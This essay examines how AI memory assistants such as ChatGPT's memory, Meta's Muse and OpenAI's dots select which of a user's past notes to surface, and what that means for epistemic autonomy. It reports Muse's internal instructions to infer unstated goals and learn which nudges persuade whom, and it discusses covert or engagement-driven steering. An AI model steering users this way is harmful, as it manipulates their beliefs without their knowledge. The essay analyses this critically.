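# Epistemic autonomy when AI assistants choose what people remember and revisit

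## How assistants choose which memories to bring back

A memory assistant is an AI assistant that keeps information about a user across conversations and brings some of it back later. OpenAI's ChatGPT has worked this way since 2024, and so does Muse, a personal assistant that Meta released in September 2026. An assistant's stored memories include the user's own words, the system's summaries of them, and inferences that the user never stated. Surfacing a stored memory means showing it to the user or letting it shape an answer.

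People don't have time to reread years of conversations before making a decision, so an assistant can select what to bring back. This curation includes what the assistant records, how it condenses the record, what it ranks first, and how and when it shows the result. Curation matters because people reason from their past. Someone deciding whether to leave a job draws on what they remember of good and bad months there, and on what they concluded the last time they considered leaving. An assistant that supplies part of this material has some influence on the conclusion, even when every item is accurate. That influence bears on what philosophers call epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form, check and revise beliefs by their own reasoning and standards, including when they rely on others.

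The idea of a machine that helps people remember is much older than chatbots. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush's essay *As We May Think* described the memex, an imagined desk that would hold a person's books, records and letters on microfilm. The owner would choose which items to link, building "trails" to follow again years later. In 1996 Bradley Rhodes and Thad Starner introduced the Remembrance Agent, a program that chose items for the user. It monitored what the user typed in a text editor and kept a short list of similar old emails and notes at the bottom of the screen. Lifelogging projects concentrated on recording. The best known is MyLifeBits, in which the Microsoft researcher Gordon Bell tried to keep a digital copy of nearly every document, photograph and message in his life. Photo services later brought automatic selection to a mass public. Facebook launched On This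 Day in 2015 and Apple launched Memories in 2016, and both show people old pictures they haven't asked to see. Automatic selection can go badly, as it did in December 2014, when Facebook's Year in Review feature showed the web designer Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had died that year, in a festive frame.

These systems usually returned the original item, such as a letter or a photograph, while today's assistants mostly return text they have written.

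### From recording to presenting

An assistant can only bring back what has been recorded, and the user, the company and the software all affect what that is. The user decides what to type and may say "remember this". The company decides which sources the assistant may draw on. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files in the user's library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. A single decision to connect an inbox can therefore give the assistant access to years of messages. The software then selects from this material, since it does not retain every detail of every conversation, and audits of real accounts find that the assistant usually saves memories without being asked. The record is also skewed towards what people choose to tell a chatbot, so someone who discusses work only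 when it goes badly will leave a record of bad days at work.

The next step is condensing, which reduces a long conversation to a line or two. The model chooses what to keep, following the company's instructions, usually while the user is doing something else. Suppose a user writes, "I'm fed up with this job today, though I'd miss the team if I left." The summary "User is unhappy at work" is accurate but leaves out "today" and the user's attachment to the team. David Gaertner, who writes on AI and literature, examines this step in *A Durable Synthesis of You* (2026), an essay on how companies advertise memory. The essay describes Google's March 2026 demonstration of a tool for moving memories from other assistants into its own, Gemini. The demonstration showed a block of text that described itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories. Gaertner interprets such a log as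 recording what a system decided the person meant more than what the person said. Because the essay relies on marketing copy and a mock-up, it is good evidence of how companies present condensing but little evidence of how often summaries mislead.

Ranking determines which of the condensed records an assistant retrieves at a given moment. The company sets the ranking method, which then runs without human monitoring. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for context in a user's history only when it is likely to improve the response, and determines which of the available information is relevant. Users therefore cannot easily predict when an answer will draw on their history, or which part it will use.

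The last step is presenting the memory, and it matters a great deal whether the user can see it. An assistant may show it openly by saying, "In March you wrote that the commute was wearing you down." The user can then agree, object, or remember that the trains were on strike that month. Or the memory may shape the answer silently, as when a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas and gets no meat dishes. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also use remembered details, such as a location or a diet, to write a web search query, in which case the memory affects which outside pages the user gets to read about. ChatGPT can list sources below a personalized answer, though the company cautions that the list may not include every factor. Even a complete list would leave out the memories that ranked too low to be used.

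Separately, surfacing can be requested or unrequested. In requested surfacing, the user asks for something from the past, as in "What did I decide about the mortgage last spring?" The question gives the user a standard for judging the reply, because someone who half remembers the decision will notice if the answer is off. In unrequested surfacing, the assistant brings back the memory on its own initiative, so it also picks the topic and the moment. This can be visible, as with a notification about an old plan, or silent, as with the vegetarian's dinner list. The list counts as unrequested because the user asked for dinner and not for anything from the past. Much ordinary personalization is unrequested and silent, and most of the time it is what the user would have wanted.

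### How a ranking score works

Companies say little about how their assistants rank memories, but researchers have published a simple method in full. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google populated a small simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. Every character kept a running list of observations in plain English. The lists soon grew too long for the model to take in at once, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing which observations to retrieve. The rule is old by the field's standards and was designed for fictional characters, but it is still the clearest worked example of the trade-offs that any ranking has to make.

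The rule adds three numbers, each with its own weight:

score = (weight × recency) + (weight × importance) + (weight × relevance)

Recency falls by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory, so a memory untouched for a week keeps about 43 per cent of its starting value. For importance, the language model rates each event from 1 to 10, where 1 is an event like brushing one's teeth and 10 is one like a break-up or a college acceptance. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software converts both texts into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Park and colleagues rescaled all three scores to run from 0 to 1, gave each a weight of 1, and supplied the model with the top-scoring memories that would fit.

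Two features of this design would matter if the memories belonged to a real person. The importance score is the model's opinion of how much an event matters, and the person may disagree. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so retrieving a memory makes it more likely to be retrieved again, while memories left unretrieved become less likely to return. Once a character had accumulated enough important events, the model also drew general conclusions from them and stored these in the same list, where they could be retrieved instead of the original observations.

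The weights can greatly affect which memory an assistant brings back. For example, a user asks, "Should I look for another job?" and the assistant has two notes but room for only one. Note A, from last winter, gives the user's reasons for taking their current job, which were the chance to learn a new trade and a manager who let people work without interference. Note B, from last week, describes a miserable meeting.

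| | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Total, equal weights | Total, relevance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A (why I took this job) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Note B (last week's meeting) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

With equal weights, note B scores 1.9 and note A scores 1.7, so the advice starts from the meeting. With the weight on relevance doubled, note A scores 2.6 and note B scores 2.5, so the advice starts from the user's original reasons. Note A scores higher once the weight on relevance passes about 1.67. Both notes are true, and either way the user would get a fluent, personal-sounding reply with no sign that a different weighting would have produced another one.

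The numbers are only an illustration. Companies do not publish the weights they use, and a current assistant may have no fixed formula, because a capable model can read a set of candidate memories and select the ones relevant to the question. This may well produce better choices, but it still involves weighing a recent remark against an older, more considered one, and that tradeoff is harder to inspect without a formula.

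### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, saying that it "saves you from having to repeat information" (quoted in Gaertner). In one example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a later account of how the feature developed, explains that ChatGPT wrote these "saved memories" only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It forgot anything it had not saved, and the saved memories became outdated.

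In the second stage, which began in April 2025, ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations in general, at first only for paying Plus and Pro subscribers, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT’s memory can now reference all past conversations*. It did this through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which goes through many chats and synthesizes a "memory state" that ChatGPT carries into later conversations. Users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember anything, because the process picks up context that they mention naturally. Dreaming ran alongside the saved list for about a year, and OpenAI judged that it was never good enough to work without it.

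Its successor arrived in June 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported the rollout on 5 June, first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with free accounts to follow within weeks. OpenAI says a fivefold cut in the computing needed to serve free users made the wider release practical. The new system updates its records, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Users can read and correct a high-level summary page, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that the page does not display individually.

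*ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, a Tom's Guide review, describes a change from a list that the user managed to a profile that ChatGPT writes about the user, partly from inference. The reviewer argues that a wrong fact the user once stated is easy to spot and delete, whereas a wrong assumption can affect every later answer and is the hardest error to see. This is one journalist's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits OpenAI's own description of the summary page. The reviewer left the feature on and advised most readers to do the same.

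OpenAI evaluates memory against three goals. ChatGPT should carry forward useful context, so that a user who has described a camera does not have to do so again. It should follow preferences and constraints, whether the user stated them ("I'm vegetarian") or they are implicit in a fact such as living near San Francisco. It should also stay current, for example by not recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who has flown home. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, scores on all three rose between the 2025 and 2026 systems, from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent for factual recall, from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent for preferences, and from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent for accuracy over time. Despite these large gains, the 2026 system still fell short on roughly one time-sensitive prompt in four.

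All three goals concern whether ChatGPT uses the right fact, which is sensible to test for travel plans and recipes. None of them covers whether the user's view of the past stays balanced. A system could get a perfect score and still bring back a person's complaints about their marriage more readily than the good weeks, or the evidence for a theory they favor more readily than their doubts. The recall test OpenAI describes measures whether the model uses relevant context correctly, and the company reports no corresponding score for cases in which the user would have thought better without that context.

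Keeping memories current can remove a person's earlier opinions. Rewriting a memory of a trip loses nothing, because the new sentence keeps both the event and its date. But if "thinks nuclear power is too dangerous" were replaced by "supports nuclear power", the updated record would be correct, and a person who later wanted to know why they changed their mind would not find their old view there. That view would remain in the original chats unless the user deleted them, though the assistant would no longer bring it back on its own. OpenAI does not explain how dreaming treats a change of mind.

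### The proactive assistants of autumn 2026

Until 2025, ChatGPT used its memory only after the user had typed something. In September of that year, OpenAI released a preview of a feature that delivers research without being asked, using a person's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) justifies the feature on the grounds that asking is "limited by what you know to ask for". This is a good argument for showing people things they haven't requested, and it is especially strong for memory, because people can't ask for a note they have forgotten writing.

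A year later, two companies built whole products on the same idea. Meta announced Muse, which looks like a text-message thread, on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. Meta's launch text, *Introducing Muse*, promises that it will "make suggestions unprompted and act on details that person only mentioned once". In Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video that the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party, and recalls friends' dietary restrictions before the invitations go out.

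OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September, describing them in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and limits what it may do alone. The dot then keeps working between conversations. At first only subscribers on the more expensive plans could have one, and individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. In late October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots began texting some US users updates "that may be relevant", drawing on the same memory as in the app. On 2 December OpenAI made dots available to Plus subscribers worldwide.

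OpenAI's dots remember past conversations and decisions, learn their owner's preferences over time, and contact the owner only when something requires review or attention, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. Deciding what requires attention takes a good deal of judgement. Between conversations, a dot can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, and most of what it finds will never reach the user. In its Japanese launch text, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI also promises that a dot will learn how the user thinks, and says the product's real value lies in work that arrives before the user has thought to ask for it. The company calls dots "an extension of you", a phrase Fried (2026) quoted in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*.

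These assistants mostly bring up errands, judging by the companies' examples and early accounts. OpenAI's December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, mentions an unexpected rise in an internet bill, a television that is 300 dollars cheaper than when the user bought it, and a clash in a volunteer schedule. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026), who tried both products, describes assistants that monitor the inbox, calendar and to-do list and work out what to nudge the user about. Muse also has a "Feed" that gives people ideas for using it. One ping reminded Siegler to answer a message before a deadline stated in it. Another brought up linked emails relevant to a question in a thread, which would have taken many minutes to find by hand. Reminders like these seem more likely to help a person's thinking than to distort it.

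Siegler also says companies have to respect certain limits, because people will switch off an assistant that nudges too much or reveals too much of what it has gathered. Those limits restrain the number of interruptions, but they don't protect against a lopsided selection of memories, because a user who sees only one side of their own past has nothing to be annoyed about.

According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Muse updates its files on the user every hour, along with files on the people the user mentions or corresponds with. The files on other people record how the user met each person, what they have in common, what they have quarrelled about, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group. Every night Muse analyses the day's conversations. Its internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser, tell it to infer goals that users "have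 not said out loud", and to notice inside jokes and memorable phrasing so that the relationship feels continuous. They also tell it to learn which prompts work on whom, with one internal example reading: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings and told TIME that each person stays in control of their Muse. The company also says it keeps the data out of its advertising systems. The 10 PM line is a single example from a prompt and cannot show how often Muse times its nudges this way or what they are about, but it suggests a different basis for bringing up memories. The town simulation ranked a memory by how recent, important and relevant it was. An assistant that learns when a person is most responsive can also choose the moment by its likely effect on that person. This is harmless for a reminder to stretch before bed, but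 it is less clear that it is harmless when the nudge concerns a goal the user never stated. Muse agents also strip out names and pass on what they have learned, including when nudges persuade best, so that Meta can use it to improve the product.

The designers have given less attention to surfacing memories on request. Three days after dots launched, Voorhees (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Dots* that search did not work in a dot's conversation thread. Each person had one dot, with a single thread for everything, so users had to scroll back to find something from earlier in the day.

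## What epistemic autonomy means for someone with an outside memory

People have always kept part of their past outside their heads, in diaries, photographs and their families' memories. Whether this reduces their epistemic autonomy depends on what autonomy requires. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI. It describes autonomy as a combination of authenticity (having values and motives that are one's own and don't come from manipulation), agency (the freedom and ability to act on one's choices) and competence (the ability to understand, plan and control oneself). Philosophers who write about belief have mostly argued over the narrower question of how far people can rely on others and still think for themselves.

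### Self-reliance and its critics

On the most familiar account, autonomy is self-reliance, so people should believe only what they have checked against the evidence themselves. Kant made "think for oneself" one of three basic rules for avoiding error. Oddly, someone who works alone through their old notes seems thoroughly self-reliant by this standard even if software picked the notes, because every reason is in their own words and every inference is their own. A strict defender of self-reliance could reply that the person should have read all of their notes, but that would make it impractical for anyone with years of records to decide anything.

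Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, called self-reliance a "romantic ideal". A person could study enough to stop depending on any particular expert, but anyone who tried this on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Hardwig argued instead that a person can rationally believe something without seeing or understanding the evidence for it, as long as they have good grounds for thinking that somebody else's belief in it is well supported. For example, a 1983 particle physics paper had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. If such a group knows anything, its members know it partly by trusting one another.

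Hardwig's layperson still has grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument directly. Users of memory assistants are laypeople in this respect, even though they lived through the events. They can't see the stored memories that ranked too low to appear, so they can't test whether the selection was fair and have to rely on what they know about whoever designed it.

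Linda Zagzebski doubts that the great philosophers ever defended self-reliance. Hardwig finds the ideal in Descartes and Kant, but *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), a summary of her 2012 book, holds that neither philosopher's work supports it. She argues that people cannot check their faculties without using them, so anyone who thinks has to trust themselves to some degree. Since other people have much the same faculties, consistency requires some trust in them too. When a person carefully judges that someone else is more likely to reach the truth, governing oneself well means believing what that other person believes. Under her "pre-emption thesis", the authority's belief then replaces the person's own reasons instead of being added to them.

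According to a review, *Epistemic Authority* counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a memory assistant could presumably qualify. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) objects that replacing all of one's own reasons with an authority's view causes problems. This worry seems serious for a decision such as leaving a job, which people usually want to understand as well as get right.

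Zagzebski argues that people have no final check on whether a belief is true except that it survives their careful reflection, now and in the future. This check works well only if later reflection brings up reasons against the belief as well as reasons for it. If an assistant keeps returning only the notes that support a belief, the belief will survive every review, but its survival will be weak evidence that it is true.

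Several recent philosophers treat dependence as part of autonomy. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that good thinking consists in thinking with others, and that "intellectual autonomy" is at best a misleading name for it. Carter and Levy's book *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026) extends the argument to tools and technology, holding that the kind of autonomy worth having requires them. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, hold that autonomy comes in degrees and has several typical features, including working things out for oneself and trusting others with good reason. On any of these views, a good memory assistant could make a person more autonomous.

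The difficulty then is telling help from interference. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project, which Levy leads, studies when support for people's thinking becomes paternalism, and suggests that deferring to others about facts is much less problematic than deferring to them about values. An assistant's memories involve both facts and values. "When did I last see the dentist?" has a factual answer, while the answer to "Was I happy in that job?" depends a good deal on what the person counts as happiness at work.

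### Where a belief comes from

J. Adam Carter's *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022) offers a more exact condition, based on a belief's history. It starts from a well-known thought experiment in which Mr Truetemp unknowingly has a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Most philosophers agree that he doesn't know the temperature, and Carter argues that this is because the belief didn't come about through him. In a second example, Ann and Beth both correctly believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe. Ann read it in a book, while scientists brainwashed Beth into believing it, so only Ann knows it.

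According to Chris Tweedt's review of *Autonomous Knowledge*, Carter holds that a belief lacks autonomy when the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted their cognitive abilities and, because of this, cannot easily give it up. Tweedt thinks the second condition causes too many beliefs to count as autonomous. If a device implanted beliefs but also made its owner drop them when good counterevidence appeared, those beliefs would count as autonomous, although Carter says they should not.

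Most curation passes Carter's test easily. A user who reads a true note from last March is using their abilities in the ordinary way, and would change their mind if they came across a good reason to. But the assistant partly controls whether they come across one. A person can be willing to give up a belief and still keep it for years because the assistant never showed them the notes that would have changed their mind. Carter's test is a narrow test for knowledge, and a belief can pass it while resting on a badly skewed sample of the person's own past.

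### Otto's notebook

A different argument holds that an outside record can be part of a person's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. On their account, a "Twin Otto" who wrongly wrote down 51st Street believes the museum is there, and goes to 51st Street.

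Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case a clear one. A memory assistant shares some of them.

| Condition | Otto's paper notebook | A memory assistant |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant | Holds | Holds for heavy users |
| The information is directly available without difficulty | Holds, since he can turn to any page | Partly fails, since the ranking affects which memories reach the user |
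| He automatically endorses what he finds | Holds | Often holds for memories the user sees; with silent ones, the user can endorse only the answer |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did | Holds | Fails for summaries and inferences that the user has never read |

"The Extended Mind" questions the fourth condition, because people may also acquire beliefs without noticing, or through tampering. The second condition, that the information be easily available, matters more here. The paper concedes that there might be a problem if Otto's notebook were often unavailable when he needed it. If a paper notebook went missing, all its pages would go at once, and Otto would notice. When a ranking method leaves out a memory, it is as if one page were missing from a notebook that still seemed complete. The third condition makes this worse, because the automatic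 trust that is part of what makes the notebook Otto's memory would also keep him from wondering which pages he wasn't seeing.

A memory may still be one's own when someone else helps select it. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in a close couple can hold some of the other's beliefs, and they say that a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility is what matters in such cases. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name and whose wife Nell recognized people for him in crowded lobbies. She presumably decided which names to supply and when, but he could also ask her for a name she had not offered.

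If an assistant counts as part of its user's memory, its maker should meet a higher standard. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person, and a company that changed its assistant's ranking weights overnight would be interfering in this way. If the assistant does not count, its reminders are closer to testimony from an outsider, and the user has a layperson's reasons to ask who selected them and why. OpenAI describes its dots as "an extension of you", which suggests that the stricter standard should apply. Clark and Chalmers do not say whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but psychologists have since run experiments in which they secretly altered people's outside records.

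### Objects that carry a life story

Much of what assistants store concerns the user's own life rather than facts about the world, such as a museum's address. In *Extended mind and artifactual autobiographical memory*, the philosopher Richard Heersmink separates "cognitive artifacts", which people use for practical tasks, from "evocative objects", which they use to remember their personal past. A shopping list belongs to the first group and a wedding photograph to the second. In an earlier paper, *The narrative self, distributed memory, and evocative objects* (2018), Heersmink argues that evocative objects matter because who we are is essentially our unfolding life story, which determines our present beliefs and desires and directs our future goals. Diaries, souvenirs and lifelogs help hold that story together, so the self is partly spread over them.

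Heersmink also describes "autobiographical dependency", the degree to which someone needs an object to remember an experience. It can be weak, as when a photograph adds a detail to a holiday one remembers well, or so strong that the memory exists only in the combination of person and object. This helps in judging assistants, because a skewed selection can do little to a memory the person would have had anyway.

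*Who chooses your past?* (2026), a conference paper, argues that surroundings shape memories as well as store them, even when souvenirs stay where their owner puts them, and that some surroundings make particular kinds of story easier to tell. A shelf of wedding photographs, for example, favors the story of a happy marriage. An assistant is more active than a shelf, since it picks a different item for each occasion and often rewrites it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) anticipate a possible future in which AI "archivists" reorganize society's shared knowledge and so affect which parts of it stay accessible and salient. Products such as ChatGPT and Muse already do this on a small scale with individual people's records.

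The most ambitious proposal of this kind is "cognitive co-regulation". Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that people should treat AI as a component of the user's own thinking rather than as an outside system to control. The person and the machine would limit each other, with the person keeping responsibility for goals and value judgements and the machine contributing pattern-finding and fast synthesis. Gutoreva and colleagues accept handing over mental work in principle, but they worry about "unstructured delegation", in which the machine also takes over evaluation and nobody adjusts the person's role to match. One ability at risk is source monitoring, which means keeping track of whether a belief came from seeing something, inferring it or hearing it from somebody. A user who can no longer tell their own past opinion from an assistant's inference about them has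 lost some of that ability.

Gutoreva and colleagues also argue that AI acts before conscious deliberation begins, by shaping what gets a person's attention, and that ordinary oversight doesn't reach this level. This fits silent surfacing very well, but their remedy, in which each side limits the other, is harder to apply because it only works if the user can push back. At present the company can change the ranking whenever it likes, and the user mostly can't see it. The paper reports no experiment, but it suggests measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions.

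### Ten true notes

An accurate reminder can mislead. Suppose someone deciding whether to leave a job has kept a diary of ten notes about the decision, five in favor of leaving and five against. Suppose also that the notes are independent evidence of equal strength, so each note in favor doubles the odds that leaving is the right decision and each note against halves them. The person starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1.

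Reading the whole diary doubles the odds five times and halves them five times:

1 × 2⁵ × (½)⁵ = 1

The odds are still 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. Now suppose an assistant surfaces four of the notes, three in favor and one against:

1 × 2³ × ½ = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The person wrote all of these notes, the notes are true, and the reasoning from them is sound. The person went from undecided to fairly confident because the other six notes were missing. A company could check every surfaced memory for accuracy and find nothing wrong.

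Even a random draw can produce a lopsided set, so a lopsided set does not prove that the selection rule is biased. Of the 210 ways to draw four notes from this diary, 100 give a three-to-one split in one direction or the other. But random draws favor staying as often as leaving, so their errors tend to cancel out across many decisions, while a biased rule pushes the same way each time. A rule can be biased in this way even if it has nothing to do with jobs. If the person wrote most of the notes against leaving in the spring and most of those in favor last month, ranking by recency will tilt the set toward leaving.

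A reader who knew the assistant's rule for choosing notes could correct for it. If the assistant always shows three notes in favor and one against, provided the diary has that many, a reader who knows this learns almost nothing from the split and should keep their estimate near 50 per cent. If the reader instead knows that the assistant tends to show three in every five notes in favor and one in every five against, they can infer that the diary holds about five of each, and their estimate returns to 50 per cent. Even knowing only that the diary holds ten notes would help, since the reader could ask for the other six. A general assurance that the assistant uses whatever is relevant gives the reader no information for making such a correction.

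Real notes are rarely independent. Five complaints from the same bad week may amount to one piece of evidence, in which case the full diary is misleading and a good selection would be more accurate.

### Hidden influence that nobody intended

The assistant in this example has steered its user, because steering includes any change in beliefs caused by selection, intended or not. Manipulation is a more serious charge, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

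Under this definition, a recency ranking that happens to favor leaving is not manipulation, because nobody intended to make the user leave. There is good reason to require intent, since rain can darken someone's view of their job without their noticing, and rain doesn't manipulate people. The requirement also keeps much useful personalization from counting as manipulation, such as the vegetarian's dinner list, though the list probably wouldn't count anyway because it exploits no weakness.

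Intent can also be indirect, however. A company might train its assistant to keep people talking, and later discover that it does so by bringing back their worries. Nobody intended any particular user to dwell on any particular worry, but once the company knows and carries on, the lack of intent is a poor defense. Muse's internal instructions to learn which prompts work on whom are a real case somewhere in the middle. Somebody wrote them to make nudges effective, but no person selects the individual nudge. Whether the influence is covert is just as debatable, because users can open the file and read the instructions, but very few are likely to.

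The dispute about intent matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but much less for epistemic autonomy. The person at 80 per cent is equally misinformed whether a designer planned it or a ranking formula produced it by accident, and an experiment can measure the shift without establishing anyone's intent. Covertness is the part of the definition that bears directly on autonomy, and it comes in degrees. Most users know that their assistant chooses what to show them from their past, but far fewer could say what it left out on a given day.

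### Selecting for the user's own good

Some hidden selection might be good for people. In *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended withholding evidence from people, without asking them, so that they end up with more accurate beliefs. In his main example, American courts can exclude evidence, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, on the grounds that jurors would give it too much weight. Goldman argued that the practice can be justified, depending on the case, if it leads jurors to more correct verdicts.

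The argument also applies to memory. A parent might write 40 furious notes about a job during two sleepless weeks with a new baby, and six thoughtful ones over the rest of the year. An assistant that surfaced notes in proportion to their number would show mostly the furious ones. If it instead showed one angry note alongside several of the thoughtful ones, it would be withholding true material but would very likely give the parent a better picture of the year.

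Courts have safeguards that memory assistants lack. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can argue about what to exclude, and a higher court can overturn the judge, who is supposed to have no stake in the verdict. When an assistant leaves out a note, nobody argues for including it, and the company usually has a stake in whether the user keeps coming back. Hardwig accepts that sort of interest as a reason for refusing to defer. Goldman's case also depends on there being a truth for the jurors to get right, such as whether the defendant did it. But whether the parent should leave the job depends partly on what the parent cares about, and there an assistant has no obvious claim to know better.

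Much of the problem disappears when the user asks for the filter. Someone who tells their assistant "don't show me anything I wrote after midnight" has made the kind of judgement Zagzebski requires, that they will do better with the filter than without it. The assistant is then following the person's own standards, which isn't paternalistic. Accepting a company's terms of service is a much weaker justification, because the user has made no judgement about the particular rule. An unrequested filter seems easiest to defend when the user knows about it and, unlike a juror, can switch it off.

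### Human memory is selective too

The best objection to worrying about curation is that nobody's memory matches the standard used so far, which is a complete diary and a reader who weighs every note correctly. After a miserable meeting, a person without an assistant may recall three bad days and one good one, and still reach 80 per cent. People in a low mood find unhappy memories easier to recall. They also tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were. A dated note can correct both errors. Someone who now supports nuclear power and believes they never had strong doubts could learn otherwise from an old message. More generally, Heersmink says that objects help people remember their past more reliably and in more detail. An assistant that brought back two notes on each side after the bad meeting would leave its user better informed than their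 own memory would and, on most of the accounts above, more autonomous.

Unaided memory is also selective, so curation doesn't harm autonomy simply by being selective. A fair test should often compare an assistant with the user's unaided memory, because a perfect record is too strict a standard. Whether a particular assistant is an improvement depends on the direction of its bias and whether that offsets the user's own bias or adds to it. The two kinds of selection also affect each other, since the assistant picks from what the user chose to tell it, and the user then remembers some of what it picked.

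Defenders of the worry have a better reply than their usual one, and it is about scale. Different people's memories err in different directions, which is one reason talking things over with a friend helps. A single ranking method can affect hundreds of millions of users at once, and if it leans one way, the friend's assistant may lean the same way. The usual reply is that a person's own memory has no outside interests behind it. This is true, but it proves less than it seems to, since people's memories often flatter them, and friends and relatives who reminisce with them have interests of their own.

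People have also had a lifetime to learn how their own memory works. Many have learned, for example, not to resign on the day of an argument. Tweedt reports that Carter, in discussing skills, allows that even an implanted device can become a person's own once they have had time to learn when it misfires. Users could get to know an assistant in the same way, but OpenAI has overhauled ChatGPT's memory twice since 2024, and what users learned about the old version may not apply to the new one. But people can also be very confident about things they misremember, and a lifetime of practice does not seem to prevent this. An assistant that explained its selections would be easier to correct for than a human brain, which offers no explanation.

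### Four questions to ask of the evidence

Researchers can partly answer whether an assistant leaves its user in charge by studying four questions. The most basic is whether the user can notice that the assistant has shown only some of their notes. Someone who mistakes four notes for the whole diary has no reason to look further. A researcher could test this by giving people balanced and lopsided sets of their own notes and asking whether anything seemed to be missing.

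To correct for an assistant's selection, a user has to notice it and also understand at least roughly how it works. A person who knows that their assistant favors recent notes can give less weight to last week's meeting, much as they would to the opinion of a friend who always takes their side.

The user should also be able to contest the assistant's selection by seeing what it left out, objecting to a wrong inference, and having that objection change later answers.

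People need to be able to inspect a reminder when a decision matters, but they don't need to inspect every one. Doing so would bring back the ideal of self-reliance and lose most of the benefit of an outside memory.

The last question is whether the user can do without the assistant. Since everybody forgets things, the user should be compared with a similar person who never had one. Otto, who relies on a paper notebook, would fail this test, but nobody would think of taking the notebook away from him. The other three questions matter more for people like Otto, because they have little memory of their own with which to check what an assistant shows them.

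## Experiments on selective review and false reminders

A user can check an assistant's selection against their own memory only if the assistant hasn't already changed that memory. Experiments suggest two ways it might do so. Recalling part of the past strengthens that part and can make related memories harder to recall, even when everything in the review is true. A review that contains errors can leave people remembering things that never happened. Much of this research used word lists or staged events, and none of it used a commercial memory assistant. However, one group of psychologists tested something very close to a review that an assistant could run every evening.

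### How recalling one thing can weaken another

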